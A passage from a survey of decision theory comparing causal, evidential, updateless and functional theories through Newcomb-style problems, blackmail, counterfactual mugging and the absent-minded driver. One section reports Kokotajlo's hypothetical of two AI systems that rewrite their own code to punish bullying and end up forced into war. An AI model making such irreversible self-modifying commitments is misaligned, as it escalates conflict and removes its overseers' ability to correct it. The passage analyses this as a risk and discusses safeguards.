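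In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) rejects this kind of inference, continuing his earlier dispute with Gauthier. On the self-interest theory, an act is rational if it is expected to be best for the agent, whereas Gauthier holds that it is rational if it comes from a disposition that benefits the agent.

Gauthier claimed that acts necessary to a rational policy cannot be irrational. Parfit replies that the acts are not necessary, because the benefit comes from having the disposition and the acts are its "unwelcome side-effects". In the 1 p.m. case, for example, the predictor fills the box because the program is set to take one box, and leaving the $1,000 behind in the evening adds nothing to the agent's winnings.

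Parfit's main example is set on a desert island where two people can read each other's dispositions. One tries to enslave the other by repeatedly threatening to explode a bomb. The victim protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats, which is a reasonable gamble. Then, in a momentary lapse, the other man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Gauthier once accepted that it would be rational to ignore even this threat. Under Gauthier's later test, the victim can rationally give in, because the disposition no longer seems to have made his life go better.

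Parfit then supposes that the disposition once saved the victim's life, and that rescuers have just landed on the beach. Gauthier's revised view still implies that the victim should keep the coconut and die. Gauthier could instead require the disposition to be beneficial at the time of acting. But being trustworthy mainly helps people when they are making agreements, so this requirement would allow them to break any promise they could break quickly and secretly. Gauthier wanted to show that keeping such promises is rational.

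Parfit also uses an objection from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. Gauthier had argued that, under the self-interest theory, we should believe his rival theory, and that the rival is therefore true. But the two theories conflict, so if the self-interest theory is true, the rival is false. If the self-interest theory is false, what it implies we should believe gives us no reason to accept the rival. The same objection applies to the argument that a decision theory must be correct because an agent following CDT would replace CDT with it.

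A critic might still claim that CDT is false because a true theory would always recommend itself. However, no theory could meet that standard, since a demon could punish everyone who believed it, and the theory would then have to advise them to believe something else. Parfit imagines a demon who rewards people for believing that only someone called Bertie in a pink bow tie can act rationally. Believing this would be useful, but that would not make it true.

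Critics of CDT therefore use a weaker standard, which requires a decision theory to be stable only in "fair" problems, meaning those in which others respond to what an agent would do and not to how it decides. The demon's rewards are unfair in this sense, but Newcomb's problem is fair, and CDT is unstable there. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) defends a theory in which an agent chooses as though it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it, and claims that this theory is, so far as is known, stable in all fair problems. For example, when such an agent receives a blackmail letter, it reasons that if it were disposed to refuse, it would not have received the letter. It does not want to switch to CDT for the occasion, because an agent that would switch would attract blackmail.

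Self-endorsement does not show that a theory is good, because a terrible rule that forbade all changes would also endorse itself. It is also unclear why a theory about which acts are rational should need to endorse itself, even in fair problems. The act that brings an agent the most at the moment of choice may conflict with the disposition that others reward, and CDT can evaluate both. Concluding that CDT is wrong because it recommends its own replacement therefore requires a further premise about what a decision theory is for.

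Soares and Fallenstein want a decision rule to put into machines, and a designer has good reason to want a rule that the agent would not have to replace. A causal decision theorist could agree. Writing a program is an act, and programmers who follow CDT should write something other than CDT if the program will face predictors. In the retro-blackmail case, before anyone obtains the code, they can write in a refusal to pay, although the agent would never install it later. The programmers and the agent may want the same thing and both reason causally, yet they disagree about what the program should be. This is a strong argument against building CDT agents for such an environment, but it leaves open whether the agent makes a mistake when it pays.

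### Racing to commit first

In the cases so far, only one party could commit. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo 2019) considers what happens when several can. Its agents choose entirely by expected consequences and do not care how their options came about. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to yield, and will itself yield to a credible threat unless it has enough reputation to protect. Each agent therefore gains by committing before the others do.

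The game of Chicken illustrates this. Two drivers head towards each other, and the first to throw out their steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. Suppose that if only one driver swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 0, and if they crash, each gets −10. One driver has credence c that the other has already thrown out their wheel. If the other has not, they will see what this driver does and respond.

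```
throw out the wheel = (1 − c) × 1 + c × (−10) = 1 − 11c
keep it and swerve  = (1 − c) × 0 + c × (−1)  = −c
```

Throwing out the wheel is better if c is below 0.1. But the other driver can make the same calculation at the same time, and if both find the risk acceptable, both throw out their wheels and crash.

Kokotajlo points out that an agent is "first" if others learn of its commitment before they make their own choices, regardless of who committed earlier in time. An agent can therefore lose by learning too much about the others too soon, since it will then adapt to their commitments. The agents would collectively benefit from thinking longer before they commit, but each has a reason to commit while it still knows little.

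In his example, two advanced AI systems each think about game theory and then edit themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. Years later they meet, each sees the other's demand as bullying, and their commitments force them into a war.

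Kokotajlo argues that even such capable systems may make bad commitments, because the pressure to be early may lead them to commit before they are wise enough to see the danger. Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today, but he argues that this may not hold for AI systems. People find it hard to bind themselves for life, while a program could do so by changing its code. Others might also find the program's commitment easier to believe, and some AI systems may be hard to retaliate against. When he first heard of updateless choice, Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he could not commit himself. He is not certain that commitment races will be a serious problem.

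One possible safeguard is to make every commitment provisional for a fixed period, so that each party can see what the others have announced before confirming or withdrawing its own. This might start a new race over the announcements, but it would be less dangerous because the parties could still back out. Another safeguard would make conflict less harmful if it happens. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, discusses changes to how agents bargain that leave none of them worse off. It cites a 2024 result by DiGiovanni and colleagues giving conditions under which each agent would prefer to adopt the same change, and under which none would end up worse off than if it had conceded everything the others demanded. But if such changes are harder to encourage once one agent has moved first, an agent that waits too long to commit to them could lose the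 opportunity.

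## Choosing a whole policy before the observations

In the retro-blackmail case, the agent starts running too late to bind itself. Under several theories, it doesn't need to. The agent works out which policy it would have chosen in advance and follows that policy, even if it never made such a choice. This is updateless choice, and it demands more than resolute choice, which only requires the agent to carry out a plan it did adopt.

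### Paying after the coin has landed

In counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov proposed in 2009, a predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, provided it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent knows that the predictor is honest and never wrong, but first hears of the game after the coin has landed tails.

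```
U(policy of paying)   = ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = 4,950
U(policy of refusing) = 0
```

Paying is the better policy, but an agent that has seen tails refuses under both CDT and EDT. The CDT agent refuses because paying would cost it $100 and cause nothing good. The EDT agent refuses because it already knows that it will not get the $10,000, so paying would not be good news. Yet before the toss, either agent would have spent up to $4,950 on a device that forced it to pay on tails. Paying is still the better policy if the predictor is imperfect, as long as its probability of being right is above 0.505 whichever policy the agent has.

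Unlike the hitchhiker, who has been rescued before paying in town, an agent that pays here gets nothing in return, because the reward would have come only if the coin had landed the other way. Paying would also fail Gauthier's later test for keeping a commitment, since it leaves the agent $100 worse off than if it had never had the policy. An updateless agent pays anyway, because it gives heads the same weight as before the toss.

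### Two changes that only work together

Updateless choice changes CDT in two ways. The agent chooses a policy instead of an act, and it evaluates the policy with the credences it had before its observations. A version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent shows why updateless choice needs both changes.

The first box holds $1,000, as before. The predictor, which is right 99% of the time, puts $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the second box full. The agent looks and sees the million. Taking both boxes gives $1,001,000 and taking one gives $1,000,000, so CDT and EDT both favour taking both. But an agent whose policy is to take both boxes on seeing the million will usually find the second box empty.

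Suppose the agent chooses among policies instead of acts but still takes into account that the second box is full. A policy of taking both boxes is then worth $1,001,000 and a policy of taking one is worth $1,000,000, so the agent still takes both. Now suppose it changes only its credences, ignoring what it sees but still treating its choice as an intervention on its act. It then faces the original Newcomb's problem, where CDT favours taking both boxes.

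If it makes both changes, it compares

```
take one box if the second is full: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000
                                    = 990,010
take both if the second is full:    0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000
                                    = 11,000
```

(In each case it takes the $1,000 if the second box is empty.) The agent therefore takes one box and leaves behind $1,000 that it can see and could have taken.

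Many people who would take one box in the original problem seem to reason this way. When Schwarz taught the problem to undergraduates, few of the one-boxers accepted EDT. After discussion, many of the one-boxers agreed that their reasoning also supported taking one box when both boxes are transparent, even though EDT recommends taking both in that case.

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this problem has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, with the million in place of the rescue. Yet some philosophers think the hitchhiker should pay but the agent should take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the framing influences these philosophers, because a hitchhiker who refuses to pay betrays someone who saved her life. They conclude that we should not trust our intuitions about either case very much. A causal decision theorist could accept the comparison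 and conclude that refusing to pay the driver is ungrateful but not irrational.

### Where each theory cuts the diagram

The theories differ in what the agent imagines changing when it considers a different choice:

```
an act:              E[U | do(act = a), observation = o]
a policy:            E[U | do(policy = π)]
a function's output: E[U | do(F(x) = a)]
```

E[U | …] is the expected utility under the conditions after the bar. CDT uses the top formula, in which the agent sets its act and takes its observation o as given. In the middle formula, the agent sets its whole policy π and does not condition on its observation. Functional decision theory (FDT) uses the bottom formula, where F is the agent's decision function, the mathematical rule that its reasoning carries out, and F(x) is that rule's output for input x. The observation appears only as part of x.

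*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* shows these differences in a diagram with two levels. The lower level contains events, such as the act and the prediction. The upper level contains the mechanisms that produce those events. The mechanism behind an act is the agent's decision rule, which amounts to its policy when it has only one decision to make. In the original Newcomb's problem, the diagram is

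```
decision rule ─────→ method of prediction
      │                       │
      ↓                       ↓
     act ────→ payoff ←── prediction
```

When both boxes are transparent, an arrow also runs from the prediction to the act, because the agent sees what the predictor has done before it chooses.

Under CDT, the agent sets the act and deletes the arrows leading into it, so the prediction stays as it was. Under EDT, the agent deletes no arrows, and learning its act gives it evidence about its decision rule and therefore about the prediction. When the agent can already see the million, however, its act gives it no further evidence about the prediction. Under a policy theory, the agent intervenes one level higher, on the decision rule. The arrows leading out of the decision rule remain, so the act and the prediction both change.

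Policy-based CDT and FDT differ in the case of the copy in the next cell. The two prisoners run on the same source code, and there are two ways to interpret an intervention on one prisoner's decision rule. On the physical interpretation, the intervention changes the result of running the code only in that prisoner's cell. It deletes the arrow from the code to the prisoner's rule and leaves the copy's rule unchanged, so the prisoner confesses. On the logical interpretation, the intervention changes what the code produces everywhere it runs. The copy's rule then changes too, so the prisoner stays silent.

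| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, million visible | Copy in the next cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Stay silent |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Confess |
| FDT with updating | One box | Both boxes | Stay silent |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Stay silent |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Confess |
| FDT | One box | One box | Stay silent |

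The middle column depends only on whether the agent updates. FDT's logical diagram makes no difference there, although it does in the case of the copy.

The theories also differ in what an agent must know to apply them. For EDT, the agent could watch similar agents in the same situation and record their acts and outcomes. CDT would require an experiment in which someone assigns acts at random and the predictor cannot foresee the assignments. For updateless CDT, the experimenter would have to assign whole decision rules at random. FDT requires knowing how the world depends on the output of a mathematical function, and nobody has worked out what experiment would show this. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* therefore suggests updateless EDT as a probable substitute for FDT, since the two seem to disagree only in problems that philosophers regard as badly defined.

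Evaluating policies in advance can help an evidential agent even when it cannot influence the outcome it fears. In a case from *Functional Decision Theory*, a homeowner has heard a rumour that she has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts how she would respond to a letter demanding $1,000. It sends the letter only if she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and will not pay. Once she has the letter, paying is strong evidence that she has no termites, so under EDT she pays. Suppose the probability of termites is 1% whichever policy she adopts. Her expected loss is then $10,990 if her policy is to pay and $10,000 if it is to refuse, so under updateless EDT she refuses. A CDT agent also refuses, even without considering policies, because paying cannot get rid of termites.

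### The predictor's rule

What an updateless agent should do with transparent boxes depends on exactly which question the predictor asks. So far, it has asked what the agent would do on seeing the second box full. It could instead ask what the agent would do on seeing the second box empty, and put the million there if it predicts that the agent would still leave the $1,000. With an accuracy of 99% in each case, the four policies are worth

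| Policy | Predictor asks about a full box | Predictor asks about an empty box |
|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Take one if full, both if empty | $990,010 | $10,990 |
| Take both if full, one if empty | $10,010 | $990,990 |
| Always take both boxes | $11,000 | $11,000 |

Under the second rule, an updateless agent that sees the million takes both boxes, as a CDT agent would. If it sees an empty box, it takes only that box and leaves with nothing. Its policy has to give up money in this case because the prediction was about what it would do on seeing an empty box.

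In some versions of the problem, the predictor forecasts only whether the agent will take one box. Neither forecast can be correct if the agent's policy is to take both boxes when the second is full and only the second when it is empty. If the predictor forecasts one-boxing, it fills the box and the agent takes both. If it forecasts two-boxing, it leaves the box empty and the agent takes one. This contradicts the assumption that the predictor is reliable. Under the opposite policy, either forecast would be correct, so the problem does not determine what will be in the box.

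The philosopher Christopher Meacham avoided the contradiction by forbidding agents to have policies that falsify the prediction. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* recommends making the prediction depend on the agent's decision rule instead of its act. If the prediction depended on the act, the diagram would contain a loop, because the act also depends on the prediction. A forecast of how the agent would respond to one particular observation follows this recommendation and leaves every policy available.

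### Four policy theories

Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, an Oxford thesis, defends policy-based CDT. Its diagrams show only physical causes and effects, but they include a variable for the agent's policy. The agent gives an act a the score

```
U(a) = Σ P(o | do(policy = "choose a in this problem")) × u(o)
```

The sum runs over the outcomes o. The theory still ranks acts, but by what would happen if the agent were the kind that chooses them. (Plan-based CDT also avoids judging acts one by one, but it evaluates plans for the agent's own later acts.) Barnett believes the result is equivalent to Spohn's version of CDT, in which a decision causes both the act and the prediction.

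A critic might object that agents choose acts, and that their policies are part of what they are. Barnett replies that a policy is only a collection of pairs, each matching a decision problem with an act, so an agent that is free to choose the act in each problem is free to choose the policy. A defender of CDT can accept this and still deny that the earlier effects of having a policy should count when the agent acts.

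Another objection is that an agent should not act as if it prepared well when it may not have. Barnett considers someone deciding whether to join a gym, which costs $600 and is worth $550 to her. If she registered in advance, she gets $100 off, but she cannot remember whether she did. The best policy was to register and then join, for a gain of $50. If her credence that she registered is p, her expected gain from joining now is 50p − 50(1 − p), or 100p − 50, so she should join only if p is above one half. A policy theory, however, might seem to require her to join whatever she did before.

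Barnett gets this answer by counting two policies as different only if they disagree about the present act. The agent's policy is then either to join or not to join, and her credence that she registered stays at p. Barnett admits this may look contrived. If the agent's policy also covered registering, and she were sure she had followed it, she would join whatever p was. Barnett replies that the agent cannot be sure she followed such a policy and also be unsure whether she registered.

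The verdicts of policy-based CDT also depend on which physical thing the policy is, so two people could both intervene on "the policy" in a purely causal diagram and still disagree. In the retro-blackmail case, Soares and Fallenstein argued that an agent choosing its policy causally would still not edit its program, because the researcher already has a copy of the original code. Barnett disagrees, taking the policy variable to stand for the earliest physical thing that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure, which here is the original code. A policy of making the edit then leads the researcher to expect it, so the agent makes the edit and avoids the blackmail. The same reasoning would seem to let two prisoners with the same code stay silent, if both of their policies come from the code someone copied.

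Meacham's cohesive decision theory, which he published in 2010, covers every decision problem the agent might ever face. Barnett gives its formula as

```
U(π) = Σ P(ICᵢ) × Σ ICᵢ(o : π) × u(o)
```

ICᵢ is a set of initial credences, those that the agent should have had with no evidence at all. The agent may be unsure what they were, so it averages over the possibilities. The colon is deliberately ambiguous between a causal and an evidential reading, so there are two versions of the theory. Meacham thought it regrettable for a theory to require agents to act differently from how they would have bound themselves to act, which cohesive theory never does.

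Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, from 2009, also has the agent evaluate its policies without updating on its observations. But Dai describes the agent as a computation, which may run in many places at once. Choosing a policy means deciding what that computation returns, which has consequences wherever it runs. In later versions that use diagrams, the formula looks the same as in policy-based CDT, but some arrows in the diagrams stand for logical relations instead of physical causes.

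FDT, as Yudkowsky and Soares present it, also uses logical relations. In their main formula, the agent chooses its decision function's output for its present input, though they prefer a version in which it chooses a whole policy. The two versions come apart in some problems with several agents. On seeing the million in the second transparent box, an FDT agent imagines that its function returns "take both" for the input "the second box is full". In that case, the predictor would probably have foreseen this and left the box empty. Let q be the agent's credence that it would take both boxes if the second were empty. Then

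```
F(full) = take one:  990,000 + 10q
F(full) = take both: 10,010 + 990q
```

Taking one box is better whatever q is. The agent can see that the box is full, but when it considers taking both, it mostly imagines a scenario in which the box is empty and it never receives this input.

| Theory | What the agent chooses | Credences it uses | What varies with the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | An act | Present ones | Effects of the act |
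| Policy-based CDT | A policy for this problem | Present ones, leaving out some observations | Physical effects of the policy |
| Cohesive theory | A policy for every problem | Those it should have had with no evidence | Effects or evidence, depending on the version |
| Updateless decision theory | A policy | Those from before its observations | Whatever depends on the computation |
| FDT | A function's output | Does not condition on the present observation | Whatever depends on the function |

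### Losing for certain

The most common objection to these theories is that they require an agent to accept a loss that it knows will gain it nothing. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines that you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and that a blackmailer demands $1 to keep quiet. You will never be in a similar situation again, so you have no reputation to protect. Under FDT you refuse, because people who would refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz thinks this is insane, because you are already being blackmailed and avoiding it is not one of your options.

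FDT's advice depends on how accurate the blackmailer is. Suppose ruin would cost you $1,000,000 and the blackmailer misjudges people with probability e. A policy of refusing loses you e × $1,000,000 on average, while a policy of paying loses you (1 − e) × $1. Refusing is better only if the blackmailer is wrong less than about once in a million cases. Schwarz stipulates an extremely reliable blackmailer, so the objection stands, but an updateless agent would pay an ordinary blackmailer the dollar.

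The philosopher Will MacAskill describes a case in which an agent must take one of two open boxes. The agent can see a bomb in the left box, which will kill it if it takes that box. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor put the bomb in the left box because it predicted that the agent would take the right one. If it had predicted the left box, both boxes would be empty. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. Under FDT, the agent takes the left box. As a policy, this saves $100 nearly every time and kills the agent only if the predictor errs, so it is worthwhile unless the agent values its life at more than about a hundred trillion trillion dollars. But the agent can already see the bomb, so it knows that if it takes the left box, this is one of the rare cases in which the predictor erred and the agent dies.

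Defenders of updateless choice reply that such cases cover only the rare occasions when a good policy turns out badly. Nearly everyone with the policy faces an empty box and saves $100. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly point out that, in the transparent boxes case, 99 in 100 agents inclined to take both boxes on seeing the million never see it. They also argue that if it is rational to commit to an act, it should be rational to behave predictably as though one had committed to it. The gym case shows that this principle needs a restriction for agents who are unsure what they did earlier.

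Schwarz accepts that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population than CDT agents. But he thinks a better test is how well agents do in a wide range of decision problems, however they arose, and by that test CDT agents generally do better. For example, an agent that is being blackmailed loses far less if it follows CDT. Since both sides agree about the payoffs in each case, their dispute is about whether a theory should get credit for the situations its followers avoid.

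One commenter on Schwarz's post argued that the cases where CDT does better are logically impossible, because a blackmailer who predicts perfectly would never blackmail someone who refuses. Schwarz answered that his predictors are fallible, so an agent that refuses can still be blackmailed.

To build agents that resist blackmail, Schwarz also suggests changing what they want instead of how they choose. If an agent is proud enough to prefer ruin to submission, CDT recommends refusing, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave the agent alone. If a prisoner cares about the copy's sentence as much as its own, CDT recommends staying silent. These desires would not make the agent take one box in either version of Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such problems almost never arise in a world like ours.

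In Schwarz's strongest case against FDT, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he is sure would make his life miserable. He has reason to think that his father followed FDT and faced the same choice. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. Under FDT he therefore has children, although his father's decision is long past and nobody predicted his own. Schwarz sees no sense in which FDT agents do better here than CDT agents.

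Policy-based CDT can avoid this result if the policy variable represents something in the son, because nothing about him could have influenced his father's choice. But if each prisoner's policy is also something in that prisoner alone, the prisoner with a copy in the next cell confesses. Anyone who wants the prisoner to stay silent and the son to remain childless has to explain why the prisoner may treat the copy's choice as depending on the prisoner's own, while the son may not treat his father's choice as depending on his.

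### Supposing that mathematics were different

A function that returns "take one box" for some input could not have returned anything else, any more than 6288 + 1048 could have been something other than 7336. To consider taking both boxes, an FDT agent must therefore suppose something mathematically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to do this, and they call the lack of one FDT's main drawback compared with CDT.

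In ordinary logic, everything follows from a contradiction. Schwarz notes that mathematicians reason this way when they suppose something false in order to refute it. If an FDT agent did the same, it could conclude that taking both boxes would leave the second box empty, and also that it would leave a million dollars or a round square in it. If the agent keeps its beliefs about arithmetic while supposing a false result, its credences may no longer obey the laws of probability. Schwarz also asks what else should change when the agent imagines its function giving a different answer in one problem. It is unclear whether the function's answers in other problems should stay the same. If they should not, the agent might choose an act in one problem because a different act would be useful in another.

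Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. Mathematicians reason sensibly about unproved statements, such as the conjecture that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, even though either the statement or its negation is presumably impossible. People also seem able to think about how someone's prediction of them depends on what they will decide. But a mathematician unsure of a conjecture does not yet know which supposition is impossible, whereas an FDT agent may know what its function returns and still have to consider the alternative.

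Schwarz wonders why an FDT agent does not simply suppose that it is the kind of agent that takes both boxes. Such agents could exist, so this would avoid impossible suppositions. Barnett takes this approach in policy-based CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares considered a variant in which the agent imagines having a different decision function, but rejected it because the predictor examined the function the agent actually has. For the prediction to change too, the agent would have to imagine that its actual function behaved differently, which is again an impossible supposition. Barnett can answer that the policy is a physical cause of the prediction, so a different policy would have led to a different prediction. This answer works if the predictor studied the agent or its code, but not if two agents arrived at the same procedure independently and have no causal connection.

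### Whose credences count

To choose a policy in advance, an agent needs to know which credences to use. In counterfactual mugging, the odds of a fair coin seem the obvious choice, though most other credences would give the same answer. If h is the agent's earlier credence in heads, paying is the better policy whenever 10,000h is more than 100(1 − h), or when h is above about 1%.

It is harder to say how much other evidence the agent should set aside. The agent first learned of the game after the coin had landed, so it had no earlier credences about this predictor. If it chooses as though it knew nothing yet, it must consider every predictor it might have met. Some would reward people who pay, but others might give $10,000 to people who would refuse. If the agent thought both kinds equally likely, it would have no reason to pay. The case for paying therefore requires the agent to set aside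 how the coin landed while still using what it knows about the predictor's rule.

Meacham's cohesive theory uses the credences an agent should have with no evidence. Some philosophers think there is one correct set of such credences, and others think that different agents may start with different ones. On the second view, two agents who now agree about everything could reasonably make different choices because their initial credences differed. Barnett also doubts that an agent has good reason to consult its initial credences. In Newcomb's problem, we imagine choosing before the prediction, but Barnett, following the philosopher Preston Greene, argues that this does not require us to imagine knowing less. Barnett's formula therefore uses the agent's present credences, although the theory still leaves out some observations. The thesis defends this omission as necessary for the agent to take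 account of predictors, and as useful when the agent wants to give others reliable assurances.

The difficulty extends to mathematical facts. Suppose the predictor replaces the coin with a digit of π that the agent has not yet calculated, and asks for $100 if the digit is odd. Before calculating the digit, the agent would have wanted a policy of paying. To follow that policy afterwards, it must choose as though it did not know the digit it has just calculated. But an agent that ignored everything it had calculated could not choose at all, so it must keep using some of its calculations. The online discussion *stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* refers to a 2023 draft in which Martín Soto describes why being updateless about logical facts appears impossible.

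CDT and EDT avoid this problem because an agent following either theory needs only its present credences (and, for CDT, its beliefs about causes), so it never has to decide which of its knowledge to ignore. If a programmer gives an artificial agent definite starting credences, an updateless version of the agent can use those. People have no record of their starting credences, and what they remember of their earlier opinions depends on what they have learned since.

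### One question or two

The two kinds of theory may not conflict, since an act theory may be about what to do now and a policy theory about what kind of agent to be. MacAskill defends CDT this way, arguing that defecting against a copy can be right even though the right sort of person to be is someone who cooperates. Parfit made a similar distinction between the motorist's disposition and his acts.

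One can also divide the subject by what other people can detect about an agent. If they respond only to its acts, we need a theory of acts. If they can also detect its policy, we need a theory of policies. If they can inspect the program or brain that produces the policy, we need a theory of which agent to build, and the best answer may depend on details of the hardware. On this view, theories of acts make the most simplifying assumptions and have been by far the most useful, in economics and in programs that learn by trial and error. Policy theories would be more relevant to designing an agent whose code others can read. It would then be a mistake to ask whether CDT or updateless choice is correct without first saying what the theory is for.

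This seems right about design, since even programmers who follow CDT may have reason to build something else. But it does not settle what the agent should do when it sees the million. Barnett insists that policy-based CDT is still a procedure for identifying the best act. The agent can either leave the $1,000 or take it, and the two theories recommend different acts. Anyone who separates the question of what to build from the question of what to do must say that the best kind of agent will now act irrationally. Parfit accepted that consequence, but Yudkowsky and Soares reject it. They say we would all be pleased to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, since she would get more of what she wanted. They argue that it would be strange if we then had to hide the correct theory from her for her own good. Parfit's earlier reply, that a belief's usefulness does not make it true, applies here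 too.

A more ambitious argument against separating the questions starts from what an agent is. We call something an agent partly because its many decisions serve a common purpose, but a theory that evaluates each decision on its own doesn't ensure that they will fit together. In counterfactual mugging, a CDT agent that had bought a device before the toss to make itself pay would spend up to $100 after tails to have the device removed. Its tastes haven't changed, yet it is paying to undo its own work. According to this argument, a theory on which such conflicts don't matter leaves out part of what it is to be an agent.

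Philosophers usually test a decision theory by describing what an agent believes at the moment of choice and asking what it should do. Supporters of this argument propose instead to put a whole decision procedure into a situation, let the predictor examine what the procedure would do, and measure its average payoff. The test is fair only if the agent's beliefs are accurate for agents that use its procedure. For example, an agent that always takes both boxes should not expect the second one to be full very often. In this test, a procedure that pays in counterfactual mugging averages $4,950, and one that refuses averages nothing.

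But someone who cares only about the best act after tails has no reason to accept an average that includes heads. Including the heads cases presupposes that the agent should care how its procedure does when the coin lands heads, which is what the two sides dispute. The test also requires a probability for each case, which again raises the question of which credences to use.

An agent can also have a steady purpose and still refuse to pay. Suppose it has always wanted things to go well in the actual world and does not care what would have happened if the coin had landed differently. Before the toss, it does not know which outcome is actual, so it values both in proportion to their probability. When it sees tails, it learns that only tails matters. It is like someone who is unsure what is morally important and then finds out. Its choices before and after the toss conflict, but both follow from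 the same concern. An agent that still cares as much as it did before the toss about how it would have fared on heads should pay. On this account, part of the disagreement between act and policy theories is about what the agent values, and requiring its decisions to share a purpose does not determine which purpose.

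## When the agent does not know which of its decisions it is making

An updateless agent reaches the better policy by setting aside what it has observed. An agent that evaluates one act at a time, using its present credences, can sometimes reach the same policy if it is unsure which of its decisions it is making. Philosophers call beliefs about one's own place in the world "self-locating". Someone who has lost track of the date, for example, may know the whole week's schedule but not whether today is Monday or Tuesday.

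### The absent-minded driver

The standard example comes from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A man sitting in a bar plans his drive home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (a payoff of 0) and the second leads home (4). If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel (1). The exits look the same, and he is so absent-minded that when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed the other.

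If he cannot randomise, he cannot get home. Planning to turn off gives 0 and planning to drive on gives 1, so he plans to drive on. When he then reaches an exit, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so turning off would have an expected value of 2. He now wants to turn off, although his preferences are the same and he always knew he would reach an exit. But if he turns off whenever he reaches an exit, this must be the first one, and he should drive on, so he has no ratifiable act, like the man in Damascus.

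He can do better by randomising. Let p be the probability that he drives on at each exit, using a separate draw each time.

```
value from the bar = p × (1 − p) × 4 + p² × 1
                   = 4p − 3p²
```

The expected payoff is highest, at 4/3, when p is 2/3. Even a fair coin gives 1.25. Piccione and Rubinstein credit Isbell with showing in 1957 that randomising at each choice can beat every definite plan only if the agent may face the same choice twice without knowing it. In a simpler version, from *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), the driver succeeds only if he gets home. His chance of doing so is p(1 − p), so a fair coin is the single best policy.

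Suppose the driver has settled on a 2/3 probability of continuing at each exit, and he sees an exit. If he made the trip many times, he would see the first exit every time and the second on two trips in three, so three-fifths of the exits he saw would be first exits. Piccione and Rubinstein therefore give him a credence of 3/5 that this is the first.

### Choosing for one exit or for both

What he should do with this credence depends on what he takes himself to be choosing. Suppose he thinks he can now choose a new p for this exit and any later one. Its value is

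```
3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p)
```

His expected payoff is highest when p is 1/3, which gives 9/5. Keeping to 2/3 gives 8/5, so he would abandon his plan. Since his credence about where he is also depends on his policy, a driver who reasons this way will settle only on a 4/9 probability of driving on.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any inconsistency. They argue that at each exit the driver controls only what he does there. He knows that he will reason in the same way at both exits, but he can coordinate the two choices only before he sets out. He should therefore treat his behaviour at the other exit as fixed, as a CDT agent would. If he expects to drive on there with probability 2/3, the values are

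```
exit     = 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4                   = 8/5
drive on = 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5
```

Neither act is better than the other, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. If he expected to drive on with some other probability p, his credence that this was the first exit would be 1/(1 + p), and driving on would be ahead by

```
(4 − 6p) / (1 + p)
```

He would prefer to drive on if p were below 2/3 and to exit if it were above, so 2/3 is the only stable policy.

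However, a tie gives him no reason to randomise. CDT allows him to break the tie by exiting, but if he always did that, he would end up in the disastrous area every time, and his belief that he drives on two times in three would be false. Wei Dai, in a blog post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, asks why the driver should not work out again, at each exit, which policy looked best from the bar, and follow it. This updateless procedure also works when the driver cannot randomise. In that case it recommends driving on, whereas CDT has no stable answer.

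Piccione and Rubinstein, in their reply *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), accept that Aumann and colleagues' assumptions are plausible but see no compelling reason to adopt them. They ask what "mysterious psychic process" would convince the driver that changing his mind now is no evidence of what he will do in identical circumstances later. This resembles the evidential objection to CDT. A driver who treats his choice as evidence of what he does at both exits gets a different answer. If he forms his credences in the same way, his expected payoff is (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), which is highest when p is about 0.53.

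Milano and Perea (2023) defend 0.53 as the result of Bayesian updating in *Rational updating at the crossroads*. They argue that only this policy protects the driver from a Dutch book spread over time. A commenter on Dai's post had derived the same figure and objected that it counts trips past both exits twice, although each trip yields only one payoff. The commenter thought the formula suited bets offered separately at every exit, but not the decision of where to turn. The commenter seems right, because a driver who used 0.53 would get a lower average payoff over many trips.

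| What the driver assumes | Probability of driving on | Value from the bar |
|---|---|---|
| He chooses only for this exit | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| He chooses for this exit and any later one | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| His choice here is evidence about both exits | 0.53 | 1.28 |

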